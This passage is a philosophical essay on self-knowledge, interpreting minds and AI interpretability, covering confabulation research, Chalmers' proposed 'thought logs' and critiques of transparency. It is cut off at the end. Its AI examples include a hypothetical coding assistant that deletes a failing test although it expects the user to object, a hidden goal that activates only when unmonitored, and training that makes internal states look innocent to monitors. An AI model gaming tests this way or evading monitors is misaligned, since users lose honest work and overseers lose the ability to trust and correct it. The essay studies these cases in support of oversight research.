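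On what they call a radical reading, the similarity between the two kinds of explanation suggests that people may make up most of their reasons, even for choices they really made. The similarity alone doesn't show this. A shopkeeper who can't tell forged banknotes from real ones has reason to distrust how they look, but not to conclude that most are forged. Similarly, the experiment gives a good reason not to treat confidence and detail as evidence that an explanation is true, which also matters when language models explain their answers.

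Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment but had an expert interviewer help participants describe how they had made some of their choices. The interviewer guided them back through the moment of choosing and asked what they had done and noticed, instead of asking them to justify the choice. Participants detected the switch in 80% of these cases. The researchers agreed with Nisbett and Wilson that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but concluded that people can become aware of it with the right kind of effort.

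This is strong evidence that people can do much better than they did in the original experiment, but weaker evidence that they can find out what caused their choices. Describing the moment of choosing in detail probably helps a person remember which face she chose, which is enough to catch the switch. But she could catch it every time and still be wrong about why she preferred that face. Nisbett and Wilson had already allowed that coaching people, or interrupting them in the middle of a decision, might produce accurate reports.

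### Reading oneself as one reads others

The philosopher Peter Carruthers has a theory that would explain why people confabulate without noticing. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people work out their own thoughts and wants with the same faculty that evolved for understanding others. This faculty interprets a friend from her words, face and actions. When people turn it on themselves, it can also use sensations, mental images and inner speech, but it has no access to their beliefs, intentions or decisions and has to infer them. The inference is so quick that the result feels like direct knowledge.

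Suppose the sentence "I'll go to the gym tomorrow" runs through a woman's head. On Carruthers' theory, she is directly aware of the sentence because it is a kind of imagined sound. But she has to interpret whether it expresses a decision, a prediction or a vague hope, as she would if a friend said it aloud. Carruthers also denies that the sentence could itself be the decision. A decision settles what she will do, whereas the sentence gets her to the gym only if she believes she has decided and wants to follow through. Moran could reply that reaching that conclusion after weighing the reasons just is deciding.

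Some of Carruthers' most striking evidence comes from patients in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. The left half normally controls speech, but experimenters can show such a patient a written instruction that reaches only the right half. One patient saw the instruction "walk" and got up. When the experimenter asked why, he said he was going to get a Coke. The part of his brain speaking had no information about the instruction, but he answered as if he simply knew what he intended.

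A defender of direct self-knowledge could accept all this and say that people have two methods. They normally know their own attitudes directly, and they interpret themselves only when direct knowledge fails, as it did for the patient. Carruthers answers that such a theory should predict when each method operates. He thinks people confabulate just where his own theory predicts, when the evidence available to an interpreter is misleading. He also thinks they can't tell by introspection when they are interpreting themselves, so the feeling of knowing directly is no evidence for a direct method.

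Carruthers's theory also predicts that people who have trouble understanding other minds will have similar trouble with their own. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich argued in *Mindreading* (2003) that some autistic people describe their own thoughts well despite finding other people's hard to follow, but Carruthers disputes their reading of the evidence. Another problem for the theory is that some people report thoughts without any words, images or feelings. Carruthers has to say that these people are interpreting themselves too, and it is hard to see what kind of report he would accept as evidence against him. The experiments make a good case that people often interpret themselves, but they don't yet show that people have no other way of knowing what they believe or intend.

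### A model that does not look like one

Thomas Metzinger has a broader explanation of why people don't notice these workings. He starts from the transparency of experience, meaning that a person who tries to inspect her experience of a mug finds only the mug. In *Dretske on transparency* (2019), he says this is what makes perception feel like direct contact with the world. In *Being No One* (2003), he extended the idea to the self. He argues that the brain builds a model of the whole organism, including its body, feelings and thoughts, and that the organism experiences being someone because it doesn't experience this model as a model.

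The rubber hand illusion illustrates this idea. An experimenter hides a volunteer's hand, puts a rubber hand in view, and strokes both at the same time. Many volunteers begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. They seem to have a model of their own body that now includes the rubber hand, but they experience only a hand that feels like their own.

Metzinger thinks this kind of transparency may have evolved because it presents things as real and reliable. An animal that experienced an approaching predator as merely the output of its visual system might hesitate. Similarly, a model of one's body is useful for guiding action because one takes it to be one's body. This is plausible, but the model seems to work even when people know about it. The volunteers know the hand is rubber, and the illusion persists. So even if Metzinger is right, a person could learn how her self-model works and still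 be unable to experience it as a model.

Metzinger also separates this from the claim that the mind can't be systematically wrong about itself, which he thinks clinical research has refuted. In Anton's syndrome, people blinded by damage to the visual part of the brain deny that they are blind and make up descriptions of what they claim to see. He suggests that people find the claim convincing because they never *experience* an error about themselves as an error, and mistake this for being unable to make one. This may well explain some of the appeal of Descartes' view. But such errors don't affect the argument about the evil genius, because a patient who is wrong about what he sees is still thinking.

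### Mistakes about current experience

Anton's syndrome is rare, but the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that healthy people also make large mistakes about what they are experiencing right now. One of his examples in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008) is peripheral vision. Many people think they see a wide area in front of them clearly. But if you hold an unseen playing card at arm's length to one side and slowly bring it in while looking straight ahead, you will probably have to bring it almost to the centre before you can tell which card it is. Emotions are another example. A man sulking over the washing-up may sincerely deny that he is angry while his wife can see it in his face.

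It is hard to know how common such mistakes are because nobody can check a person's experience independently. Schwitzgebel discovered this when he worked with Russell Hurlburt, a psychologist who collects reports of inner experience. They gave a woman they called Melanie a beeper that sounded at random, and she noted what was in her mind each time. They then questioned her at length about her notes. At the end, Hurlburt still largely trusted her reports and Schwitzgebel still largely didn't.

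The playing card demonstration may also be less damaging than it appears. People who try it pay closer attention to their experience, and this is partly how they learn that their peripheral vision is blurry. Schwitzgebel could answer that this supports his claim, which is about *naive* introspection. But if people can correct a careless report with a more careful one, introspection is a skill that they usually practise badly, and Petitmengin's results suggest that they can improve.

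These experiments also give little support to the claim that people have no self-knowledge, because the experimenters relied on some of it. Nisbett and Wilson accepted shoppers' reports of which stockings they preferred and students' reports of how interesting they found a film. They questioned only the explanations. The evidence suggests that self-knowledge is patchy, and worst when people explain what caused their choices and reactions. This is not very surprising, because finding a cause usually means comparing what happens with it and without it. An experimenter can do this by rearranging the stockings and asking more people, but a shopper who chooses once has nothing to compare her choice with.

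## The case that an observer could read an agent completely

Nisbett and Wilson knew how they had laid out the stockings but couldn't see what was happening in the shoppers' brains. An observer who knew everything about a shopper's brain, past and surroundings might be able to work out all her beliefs and desires, including the ones she would deny. Philosophers used this idea as a thought experiment about people in the 1970s, and it has since become a research proposal for AI systems.

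### Solving for Karl

Donald Davidson introduced the term "radical interpretation" in 1973 for the task of an interpreter who doesn't know a speaker's language and has only his behaviour to go on. She can find out which sentences he accepts as true and in what circumstances. From this she has to work out both what his words mean and what he believes, and each depends on the other. If he accepts a certain sentence whenever it snows, it probably means that it is snowing, but only if he is usually right about the weather. So she assumes that he is mostly right and mostly consistent by her own standards, which is known as the principle of charity. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson also thought it makes no sense to ascribe a single belief to someone except against a background of many others, so she has to interpret a whole system of beliefs together.

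David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) gives the interpreter much more information. She knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, the charge of every particle in his body, his physical history, and what he would do in other circumstances. From these facts she has to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words.

One of Lewis's six principles for finding the answer is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, which Lewis hoped to spell out using decision theory. For each action open to Karl, we multiply the value he places on each possible outcome by how likely he thinks it is, and add up the results. The action he takes should have the highest total. Suppose Karl takes an umbrella. If he gives carrying it a value of -2 and getting soaked a value of -10, his choice makes sense as long as he thinks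 the chance of rain is above 20%. It makes just as much sense if he gives getting soaked a value of only -5 and thinks the chance is above 40%. Watching him on other days would help us decide between these interpretations. But we could also interpret Karl as wanting to get soaked and believing that umbrellas attract rain, and with enough other odd beliefs, that interpretation could fit whatever he did.

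Lewis used his own version of the principle of charity to exclude such interpretations. The interpreter should take Karl to believe roughly what we would believe if we had his evidence, and to want roughly what we would want in his place. Nothing in his life has given him reason to think that umbrellas attract rain, so she shouldn't attribute that belief to him. But if all his schoolbooks described whales as fish, she should attribute that mistake to him. Lewis didn't want her to apply the principle too strictly, since Karl's upbringing may have taught him to jump to conclusions or to like raw eel.

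The other four principles concern Karl's language. A finite set of rules should generate the meanings of his sentences. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, he should want to shout it only when there is a lion, and expect others to do the same. His beliefs should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours. He should normally be disposed to say what he believes, unless he has reason to deceive or keep secrets.

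That last exception is a problem for an interpreter who starts from what Karl says, because she must already know whether he has a motive to lie. Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, treating his speech as just more behaviour to explain, and then the meanings of his words. This order is harder to follow with a language model, since most of what it does is produce text. An interpreter has somewhat more evidence if the model also runs programs or uses websites.

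Lewis wrote that his problem was "not any real-life task" and that the all-knowing interpreter only dramatised a question about how physical facts determine mental ones. He assumed that they do, so two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believe. If he was right, the physical facts about Karl determine all the facts about his mind, though the mental facts might still be too hard for anyone to calculate.

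Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, added that the interpreter may need facts about others of Karl's kind. He compared Karl to a mass-produced calculator. A certain hardware state means that the number 6099241494 is in register 17, because of what that state does in calculators of that model. Lewis thought the state would mean the same thing even in a defective machine where it had different effects. Similarly, Karl might count as wanting fame because he is in the state that amounts to wanting fame in most people, even if it affects him unusually. Lewis admitted that Karl's kind may be unclear. This could be a serious difficulty with a language model, whose kind might be all the copies with the same weights, all the models its developer trained in the same way, or all language models.

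### From Karl to a neural network

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, extends Lewis's problem to machines and calls the result "computational interpretation". The observer starts with a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its surroundings. From these she must work out the network's *propositional attitudes*, states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. Chalmers expects, roughly, that currently active attitudes will be found in the activations and standing ones, like the belief that Paris is the capital of France, in the weights.

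The surroundings matter because many philosophers think that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's environment. In Hilary Putnam's example, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves just like water but has a different chemical composition. When people there think about what is in their oceans, they are thinking about that liquid, not water, even if they are otherwise just like us. Chalmers suggests that an observer who lacks information about the surroundings could usually write "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water" without losing much.

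Chalmers insists on whole attitudes because knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The observer also needs to know the system's attitude to what it represents. A system that represents people dying in an epidemic may have this as a goal, predict it, or suppose it to work out how many hospital beds a city would need. Existing tools mostly find concepts. Chalmers suggests running a sparse autoencoder alongside a model to log which features are active at each step. This would only be a start, because the log wouldn't show how the model combined the concepts or what attitude it took.

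Lewis's problem is closer to a real-life task with neural networks. Nobody knows the state of every particle in Karl, but researchers know nearly all the computational facts about a network. They also need a theory that connects those facts to attitudes, and philosophers have only partial theories. Most of these appeal to what a state carries information about or how the system uses that state. Chalmers argues that with a complete theory and all the facts, we should be able to work out what the system believes and wants. He grants that such a theory may not be possible, and that the halting problem (no general method can determine whether every program will eventually stop) may prevent us from determining some facts.

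### What a thought log would contain

Chalmers proposes a *thought log* as a concrete goal for this research. A separate program would take the computational facts about an AI system and produce a running list of its attitudes. In his example, a chess program wants to win, judges that a certain queen move will probably do it, makes that move its goal, and plays it. A log might be more revealing for a programming assistant whose task is to repair some software that fails a test:

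1. Goal: all the tests pass.
2. Judgement (credence 0.9): if I delete the failing test, all the tests will pass.
3. Judgement (credence 0.8): the user would object to my deleting it.
4. Goal: I delete the failing test.
5. Action: I delete the failing test.

The numbers are *credences*, or how likely the assistant thinks each statement is to be true. Chalmers would also like *reason logging*, which links each attitude to earlier ones that played a substantial role in producing it. Here, it might link line 4 to lines 1 and 2 but not to line 3, which would suggest that the user's likely objection did not influence the decision. *Mechanism logging* would also record the internal mechanism responsible for each attitude, such as a pattern of activations. An engineer could then change the pattern behind line 2 and see whether the assistant still deleted the test.

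The reasoning that many models write out looks a bit like a thought log, but it is often unfaithful, and Chalmers thinks it probably leaves out important attitudes. A thought log would come from the model's computation, so the assistant couldn't hide line 3 by not writing it down. Chalmers doesn't think a log would guarantee safety, since a sophisticated system might find other ways to evade it.

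### Whether there is an explanation to extract

Thought logging can succeed only if a network has some internal organisation that people can describe. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that networks do have this organisation. Their *Explanatory View Hypothesis* is that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand.

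Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue from the fact that networks can handle data they have never seen. If the pollen network had only memorised its training photographs, it would be useless on new ones. If it does well on new ones, it must have picked up regularities in the photographs, which come from regularities in the world. Regularities allow shorter descriptions. For example, we can describe a pendulum's motion with an equation and the pendulum's initial position and speed, instead of recording where it is at every moment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi infer that training forms structure inside the network, and that an ideal explanation would show how the network uses this structure to get from input to output. They call this ideal explanation the network's "ur-explanation".

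This gives them a more exact definition of a faithful explanation. An explanation E is *explanatorily faithful* to a model M, over some range of data D, to the extent that the activations E gives for each layer closely match those of M. Suppose a network checks whether a number is even by looking at its last digit. Someone who thinks it divides the number by two and looks for a remainder will predict every answer correctly but be wrong about how the network works.

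Ayonrinde and Jaburi define *mechanistic interpretability* as producing explanations of neural networks that are "model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable". This means the explanations should be about the network itself, refer to things that exist in it, show how one step causes the next, and be possible to disprove with evidence.

The hypothesis is most convincing where researchers have found a network using a recognisable algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite several such cases, but accept that other networks may have memorised some answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. A copy of the network would also meet their definition of faithfulness, because it would match every activation perfectly, but it wouldn't help an observer understand the network. They therefore also need to assume that humans can understand the algorithms that successful networks learn,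 which they call the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. They present this as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without it.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

W. V. O. Quine would have doubted that there is a single correct interpretation. According to *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagined a translator who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The speaker agrees when she asks "Gavagai?" on seeing other rabbits and disagrees when she asks on seeing an owl, so she concludes that the word means "rabbit". But "undetached rabbit part" fits equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one. Quine thought there was no fact about which translation is right, so more evidence would not settle the question.

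Looking inside the agent, which Lewis's interpreter can do and Quine's translator cannot, doesn't obviously help here. If a feature in a neural network is active whenever a picture contains a rabbit, it is also active whenever the picture contains an undetached rabbit part. We could check whether the network counts one rabbit or several parts, but Quine would answer that we can reinterpret its counting too.

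Lewis conceded that the meanings of whole sentences may not settle the meanings of the words in them, as the rabbit example suggests. He also conceded that sometimes no interpretation satisfies all the principles, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief, and that several compromises may then be equally good. But he refused to accept that two interpretations could satisfy every principle perfectly and still differ about what Karl believes or wants. If someone proved that they could, he said, it would show that we hadn't yet found all the principles. He called this a "credo", and it does seem more a statement of faith than an argument.

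*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, uses Quine's point to object to thought logs. If incompatible sets of attitudes fit an AI agent equally well, there may be no unique series of beliefs and desires for a log to recover. The log's contents would then depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The log might still describe the agent usefully, but it wouldn't be a discovery about what is going on inside the agent. The abstract concludes that we must either give up the idea that an agent's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation assigns, or find and justify stricter principles.

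Chalmers could take the first option, because he is open to theories on which a state's causal connections to the world help determine what it represents. This would leave fewer rival interpretations, though perhaps still more than one. Lewis's postscripts suggest another solution, accepting only the attitudes that all the best interpretations agree on. A log made this way would have gaps, but only where the agent had no definite attitude to record.

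In practice, ordinary lack of evidence seems a bigger problem than Quine's indeterminacy. One assistant may want to help its users while another only wants their approval, and the two may behave identically in every test so far. If they would behave differently in some other situation, there is a fact about which is which, and more tests or closer inspection of their internals could reveal it. Quine's rival translations would fit the results of any test, so they couldn't lead anyone to expect different behaviour.

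### Too many beliefs, or the wrong kind of thing

Chalmers concedes that a full log of a system's attitudes may be impossible, because the list could be endless. A system that believes that Paris is the capital of France arguably also believes that Paris is the capital of France or the moon is made of cheese, and likewise for any other claim added after the "or". He suggests logging only the attitudes that are currently active, logging only the most significant ones, or letting users search for attitudes that meet some criterion.

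Leaving out the cheese matters little, since anyone who reads the entry about Paris can work out the rest. But if the programming assistant has a goal that becomes active only when nobody is checking its work, a log of its active attitudes won't include that goal while somebody is checking. A search might find it if someone thought to look. A list of beliefs also might not show whether the system has stored an answer or would have to work it out, which matters to an engineer who wants to correct the answer.

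A complete reading of an agent might also have to include its experiences, if it has any. Chalmers thinks "consciousness logging" would be harder than thought logging, because it would require a scientific theory of how physical or computational processes give rise to consciousness.

A more basic objection is that beliefs and desires may be the wrong units for describing a neural network. The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland have stressed that these are crude terms from everyday psychology, and the terms may suit AI systems even less well than people. Chalmers answers with a wider category of *generalised* propositional attitudes, which includes goals, probabilities, models of the world and any better categories that researchers may develop. Their contents need not resemble sentences, so a mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings would count. The attitudes don't require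 a mind either. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70.

This answer makes the proposal harder to refute but could also make it less informative. Saying that a thermostat has a goal adds little to an account of how it works. Knowing that the programming assistant wants the tests to pass is more useful, because it leads us to expect a range of actions, such as rewriting the code, deleting a test or changing how the software reports failures. Chalmers defends explaining systems by their attitudes on similar grounds. He accepts that a purely computational explanation will often predict better, but thinks it may be too complicated for people to follow and may miss general patterns. He also admits that defining exactly when a system has a given generalised attitude will take work.

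A language model's apparent beliefs can change with the wording of a question, which makes them particularly difficult to interpret. Chalmers thinks such a model may be making different judgements at different times without having a settled belief. If so, an accurate log would include those judgements but no settled belief.

### What would count as success

Chalmers says no broad and reliable technique for thought logging exists yet, and he expects the research to take decades. The limitations he finds in current methods suggest that a successful log would have to include attitudes nobody had thought to look for, since a probe trained to detect one proposition won't reveal a plan its designers never imagined. The log would also have to distinguish goals from beliefs and suppositions, and match what the system is doing internally.

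To test a log, one team could train a model to pursue a hidden goal, and another team that doesn't know the goal could look for it in the log. Researchers could also change the internal state behind an entry and check whether the system's behaviour changes as the entry would lead them to expect. If they altered the state behind "the user would object" and the assistant's behaviour never changed, even when an objection should have affected what it did, they would have reason to doubt that entry.

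An observer would understand a system completely if they could ask any question about its beliefs or goals and either get the correct answer or learn that there isn't one. They wouldn't need a list of everything the system believes.

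## The case against making full transparency the goal

Trying to read an agent in full might be a mistake even if it were possible. Critics argue that full transparency is impossible, that pursuing it does harm, and that it doesn't give people what they want from it. These claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true without the others. For example, someone who reads a friend's diary may learn what she hoped to and still do wrong. A firm that answers a court's request with thousands of unsorted files may harm nobody and still not help the court.

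### A story that starts in the middle

In *Giving an Account of Oneself* (2001), the philosopher Judith Butler argues that people can't explain themselves completely and that it is wrong to insist that they do. A person's life begins before she can understand or remember it, so she has to reconstruct its beginning. Butler admits to telling several versions that don't always agree. A person also has to describe herself in terms that others will recognise, and she didn't invent those terms. Finally, she always tells her story to somebody, which can affect why she tells it. A patient may be trying to win her analyst's approval without knowing it, so she leaves that motive out of her story.

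Butler calls the demand that people be coherent at all times "ethical violence." A father who insists that his son say exactly why he did something stupid may be asking for an explanation the boy doesn't have. In Butler's view, being unable to fully explain ourselves doesn't excuse what we do, because our responsibilities lie in our relations with other people, who also shaped us in ways we can't trace. But it does give us a reason to be patient with others. This seems a good account of responsibility, though it leaves open how much a court should expect a defendant to know about her own motives.

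A language model resembles Butler's person in some ways, since it learned its words from other people and cannot look back on its own training. But its developers can keep the training data and save copies of the weights during training, while no comparable record exists of a person's childhood. Butler's reasons therefore count more against a model's account of itself than against an observer's account of the model. The charge of violence is harder to apply to models. Butler worries that harsh judgement can destroy a person's capacity to reflect on what she has done, but unless a model has interests that questioning could damage, repeatedly testing it for consistency wrongs nobody.

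### Measured on someone else's scale

Butler still thinks self-knowledge is worth pursuing, but the Martinican poet and philosopher Édouard Glissant was suspicious of the wish to understand people at all. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Édouard Glissant* (2023), he demanded a "right to opacity" in 1981, when writing about small countries in the Caribbean. He explained the demand in *For Opacity*, a chapter of his 1990 book *Poetics of Relation*. He says that to understand you, I compare you with a scale I already have, which reduces you. Accepting that you are different doesn't solve the problem, because I still measure the difference from my own norm and, in his words, "admit you to existence, within my system."

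Suppose a colonial official records that a village's land has no owner because nobody there holds a deed. His record may be correct by his own definitions, but it leaves out the customs by which the villagers share the land. If he then gives the land away, the villagers are worse off than if he had known nothing about the village.

When Glissant first demanded a right to opacity, people asked him how anyone could communicate with what they didn't understand. He replied that he could like another person, or build something with her, without understanding her, and that parts of his own identity were obscure to him too. Most friendships work this way, but his reply is less reassuring when the other party might be dangerous.

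The philosopher Byung-Chul Han argues in *The Transparency Society* that where information is very easy to get, people stop trusting one another and start controlling one another, and unusual opinions become harder to hold. He compares the result to a panopticon, a prison built so that a guard can watch every cell. Unlike the original inmates, who were isolated and forbidden to speak, those in the digital version chat all day and expose themselves by choice.

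In *If Everything Is Reduced to Information This World Will Perish*, Kaltheuner complains that Han asserts more than he argues. She also notes that he mostly uses "transparency" to mean radical exposure, whereas the everyday word suggests seeing things as they really are. Someone who posts pictures of every meal, for example, may be thoroughly exposed without anyone understanding her. Han grants that transparency has a "positive core" but objects to making it absolute.

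Part of Glissant's complaint applies to machines. A researcher who labels a feature in a network "deception" also fits what she finds into categories she brought with her, and she may miss whatever doesn't fit. But this is a scientific problem, and better categories would help. The moral part of his complaint depends on a person's dignity, and on a history in which powerful countries classified the people they ruled. If a company claimed a right to opacity for its language model, the company would benefit most. *Informatic Opacity* (Blas, 2022) extends Glissant's idea to computing, but on behalf of people whom identification technologies sort and track. Han's contrast between trust and control also loses most of its force for machines, since their operators usually want control and the machine suffers no obvious indignity.

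Both arguments are still reasons to protect the people whom a machine reads. A complete log of an assistant's beliefs would include its beliefs about its users, such as who is ill and who is thinking of leaving their job. Making the assistant fully transparent to an observer would therefore reveal a good deal about its users.

### Playing only the moves one can explain

Critics also argue that pursuing full transparency can lead to worse decisions, a harm separate from any loss of dignity. In *Limits to Legibility*, Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, uses the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its search procedure looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, and its neural network judges how promising each position is. The search is easy to explain by showing the sequence of boards. The network's judgement reflects a huge number of past games, but nobody can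 easily say how. So one could explain part of AlphaGo's reasoning, but not the most important part.

Engineers could easily modify AlphaGo to produce explanations anyway. For each position, the program would find and display a few continuations that turn out the way the network predicted. A spectator might find them convincing but would learn very little about why the network rated the position highly. Kulveit thinks human minds often work this way, with one process reaching a conclusion and another making up a presentable argument for it afterwards, as seems to have happened in the choice-blindness experiments.

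He describes three harms of insisting on reasons that people can state. It encourages them to invent reasons. It makes them worse at what they do, as a Go master would be if he played only the moves he could best justify. And it can lead them to abandon good judgements. In his example, someone feels that a certain productivity system won't suit a colleague. When asked why, he mentions some research he saw discussed on Twitter, and he gives up his judgement when his friend points out that the studies are weak. But his feeling came from meeting about a hundred people on training courses, and the weakness of the studies doesn't make that experience any less reliable.

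Kulveit suggests that he should have said so, and added how often such feelings had proved right. This is good advice when there is a track record to report. AlphaGo's network, for example, deserves trust because AlphaGo wins. Kulveit's other example is the long disagreement between the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which he thinks is often a difference in taste. A newcomer has no game results to settle that disagreement. When a judgement has no track record, the stated reasons may be poor evidence, but they are most of the evidence an outsider has. Kulveit himself thinks society would benefit from somewhat more transparent reasoning.

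The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes a similar argument about public institutions in *Transparency is Surveillance*. He starts from Onora O'Neill's observation that people tend to be less truthful when they know their words will become public, as when head teachers write bland references. Nguyen thinks the result can be worse when experts are unable or unwilling to deceive, because they may start acting only on reasons that outsiders can follow, and the public then loses the benefit of their expertise.

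His example is Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors. For much of its existence, its key measure was overhead, the share of donations a charity spends on its own staff and administration. Low overhead sounds like good management, so charities competed to reduce it, and many ended up with too few people to do their work properly.

Nguyen regards the choice between trust and transparency as a dilemma with no painless solution. He doesn't conclude that charities should operate in secret, because corruption and bias also flourish out of sight. Transparency does less harm when the audience is other experts, who can understand the real reasons. It is also easier to justify when the people under scrutiny are likely to be corrupt and their overseers are careful.

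Much of this also applies to machines, but only when someone holds the system accountable for its reasons. Studying AlphaGo's network after a game does not weaken its play, but restricting it to moves it can explain would. Similarly, if developers trained a model until its internal states looked innocent to their monitoring tools, the model might still have the same aims as before.

### Files nobody can use

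Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford doubt that people get what they want from seeing inside a system. In *Seeing without knowing*, they set out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. One is that exposure achieves nothing if the guilty party doesn't mind being exposed. Companies that trade in personal data have so far withstood the many calls for openness about what they do. Another is that an organisation can hide things by disclosing too much, for example by printing out all its records so that investigators have to go through them by hand.

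People can have complete access to a system and still not understand it. When Google's photo application labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, its engineers could inspect the whole system but could not say precisely where the error arose. Even a correct diagnosis may soon be out of date, because the system may keep learning or its owners may keep changing it.

Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system instead of only inside it. For the photo application, this would mean asking who chose the training pictures, who tested the product, and what a person could do about an insulting label. They also claim that looking inside is sometimes unnecessary and always insufficient. The argument for "insufficient" is convincing, since an inspector who finds a fault still needs the authority to get it fixed. But every other kind of evidence is insufficient for the same reason, so this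 is a reason to give inspectors more power rather than to stop looking inside.

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues more directly that looking inside is often unnecessary. She objects that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a technique has made an algorithm interpretable. She adds that people usually want interpretability for some further purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, which they may be able to achieve by other means. To find out whether a lending program discriminates, for instance, a bank can compare how often the program wrongly rejects applicants from different groups, without knowing what any neuron is doing.

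The complaint about definitions has weakened because researchers have since offered more exact definitions, such as Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account of faithfulness. Her second argument is stronger. It works well for a lending program because the bank knows which problem it is worried about and can measure it. It works less well for the two assistants in the previous section, because behavioural tests had not revealed that they had different goals.

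### Whether people are any clearer

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues suspect that people hold automated decisions to a higher standard of transparency than human ones. A judge or a doctor can't fully explain how she reached a decision, but people normally accept an explanation in terms of what she believed and was trying to do. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of automated decisions should aim for the same level, and that some proposed regulations would require more.

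In the comments below Schliesser's essay on opacity, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran wrote that relying on a language model is a lot like relying on a human expert, and Schliesser agreed. Another reader answered that people put experts through training and peer review, and have long experience of human beings, while many users of language models assume they can rely on the models without anything comparable. A third reader, D. S. Battistoli, argued that a ruler can at least send an auditor afterwards to find out why a department made a decision, while no known auditor can do the same for a language model. Schliesser was reluctant to rule out such an auditor in future.

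These replies weaken the comparison without removing it. The experiments on confabulation suggest that the official may sincerely give the auditor the wrong reason, but the auditor can also check her answer against the files and her colleagues' accounts. A biased doctor harms her own patients, while a model used throughout a hospital chain repeats its mistakes at every hospital. Even if people are just as opaque as models, the lack of evidence about a doctor's internals is a poor reason to ignore such evidence about a machine. The double-standard argument is most persuasive against a rule that forbids every system nobody fully understands, because the same rule would exclude human doctors.

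### Living with opaque systems

Schliesser thinks governments have been coping with opacity for centuries. A ruler can't be everywhere, so he creates a bureaucracy to keep records and report to him. But the bureaucracy is also hard to see into, so he needs auditors, courts and specialists to check it. When organisations give language models steps that someone could previously follow, nobody can follow them any more. Schliesser regards this as a familiar problem getting worse rather than a new kind of problem.

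Schliesser worries most that people may learn less from disasters. After a plane crash, investigators work backwards from the flight recorder and the wreckage. If they can't rule out a possible cause, that can be reason enough to guard against it. When a language model contributes to an accident, investigators may be able to trace how its output did the damage but remain unsure what produced the output. Schliesser says nothing like a flight recorder exists for these models, and he wonders whether anyone could build one at a reasonable cost.

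A developer who kept the exact weights, the input and the random numbers could largely reproduce a model's failure, which nobody can do with a plane crash. Investigators would still have to work out what the model's internal states meant. A flight recorder keeps only the measurements that investigators are likely to need, so Schliesser's example supports a limited kind of transparency, chosen for a purpose.

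In a June 2026 editorial in *Science*, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at EPFL in Switzerland, warn that people are running out of time to keep AI intelligible (discussed in Pettersen, 2026, *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*). Without a sustained effort, they say, people may come to depend on systems they can't understand or guide. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they point out that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems, and that such systems understand people better and better while people understand them less.

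This is a good reply to anyone who would put off the work because the ideal is unreachable. It doesn't show that the work will succeed, or that tools built for today's models will work on models designed by other models. Pettersen also thinks complete transparency is probably unattainable, and proposes more modestly that people should be able to ask what information an assessment relies on, what the system was built to optimise, how uncertain the answer is, and who is responsible if it causes harm. An institution could answer several of these questions without looking inside the model. But a system may have learned to pursue something other than what its developers built it to optimise, and their documents record only what they intended.

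### Partial transparency is not always safer

Some of these objections, though not all, apply only to full transparency. Butler shows that no life story is complete, but a woman who can't explain her fear of dogs can still say truthfully that she crossed the road to avoid one. Han objects to treating transparency as an absolute ideal. The claim that nobody can know everything about a system isn't an argument against trying to find out whether it has a particular hidden goal.

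Other objections apply equally to partial transparency. Glissant would object even to a single label, because one category is enough to reduce a person to someone else's terms. Charity Navigator caused harm with a single number, and fuller disclosure might have helped, since donors who could see what the extra staff achieved would have had less reason to punish charities for hiring them. Ananny and Crawford's point about power holds no matter how much an organisation reveals, and Krishnan's question about what the information is for applies to every request.

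Aiming for modest transparency still leaves the risk of examining the wrong thing. A sensible precaution for AI systems is to keep some measurements for diagnosis and never reward a model for doing well on them. A developer can then learn from these measurements without teaching the model to produce the readings she hopes to see.

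## Can a system contain a complete account of itself?

An outside observer can keep her account of an agent separate from the agent, but an agent has to fit a complete account of itself inside itself. There is an old argument that this is impossible. Suppose a town paints a perfect map of itself on its main square. The map has to show the square, so it has to show the map on the square, and the map on that map, and so on without end. Similarly, an agent's complete model of itself would have to include a model of that model, and so on.

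This regress argument works for maps, because every part of the town needs its own patch of paint, but it doesn't work for descriptions. The sentence "This sentence has five words" describes itself correctly without containing a smaller copy of itself. Computer programs can go further and produce their own text exactly.

### A program that prints itself

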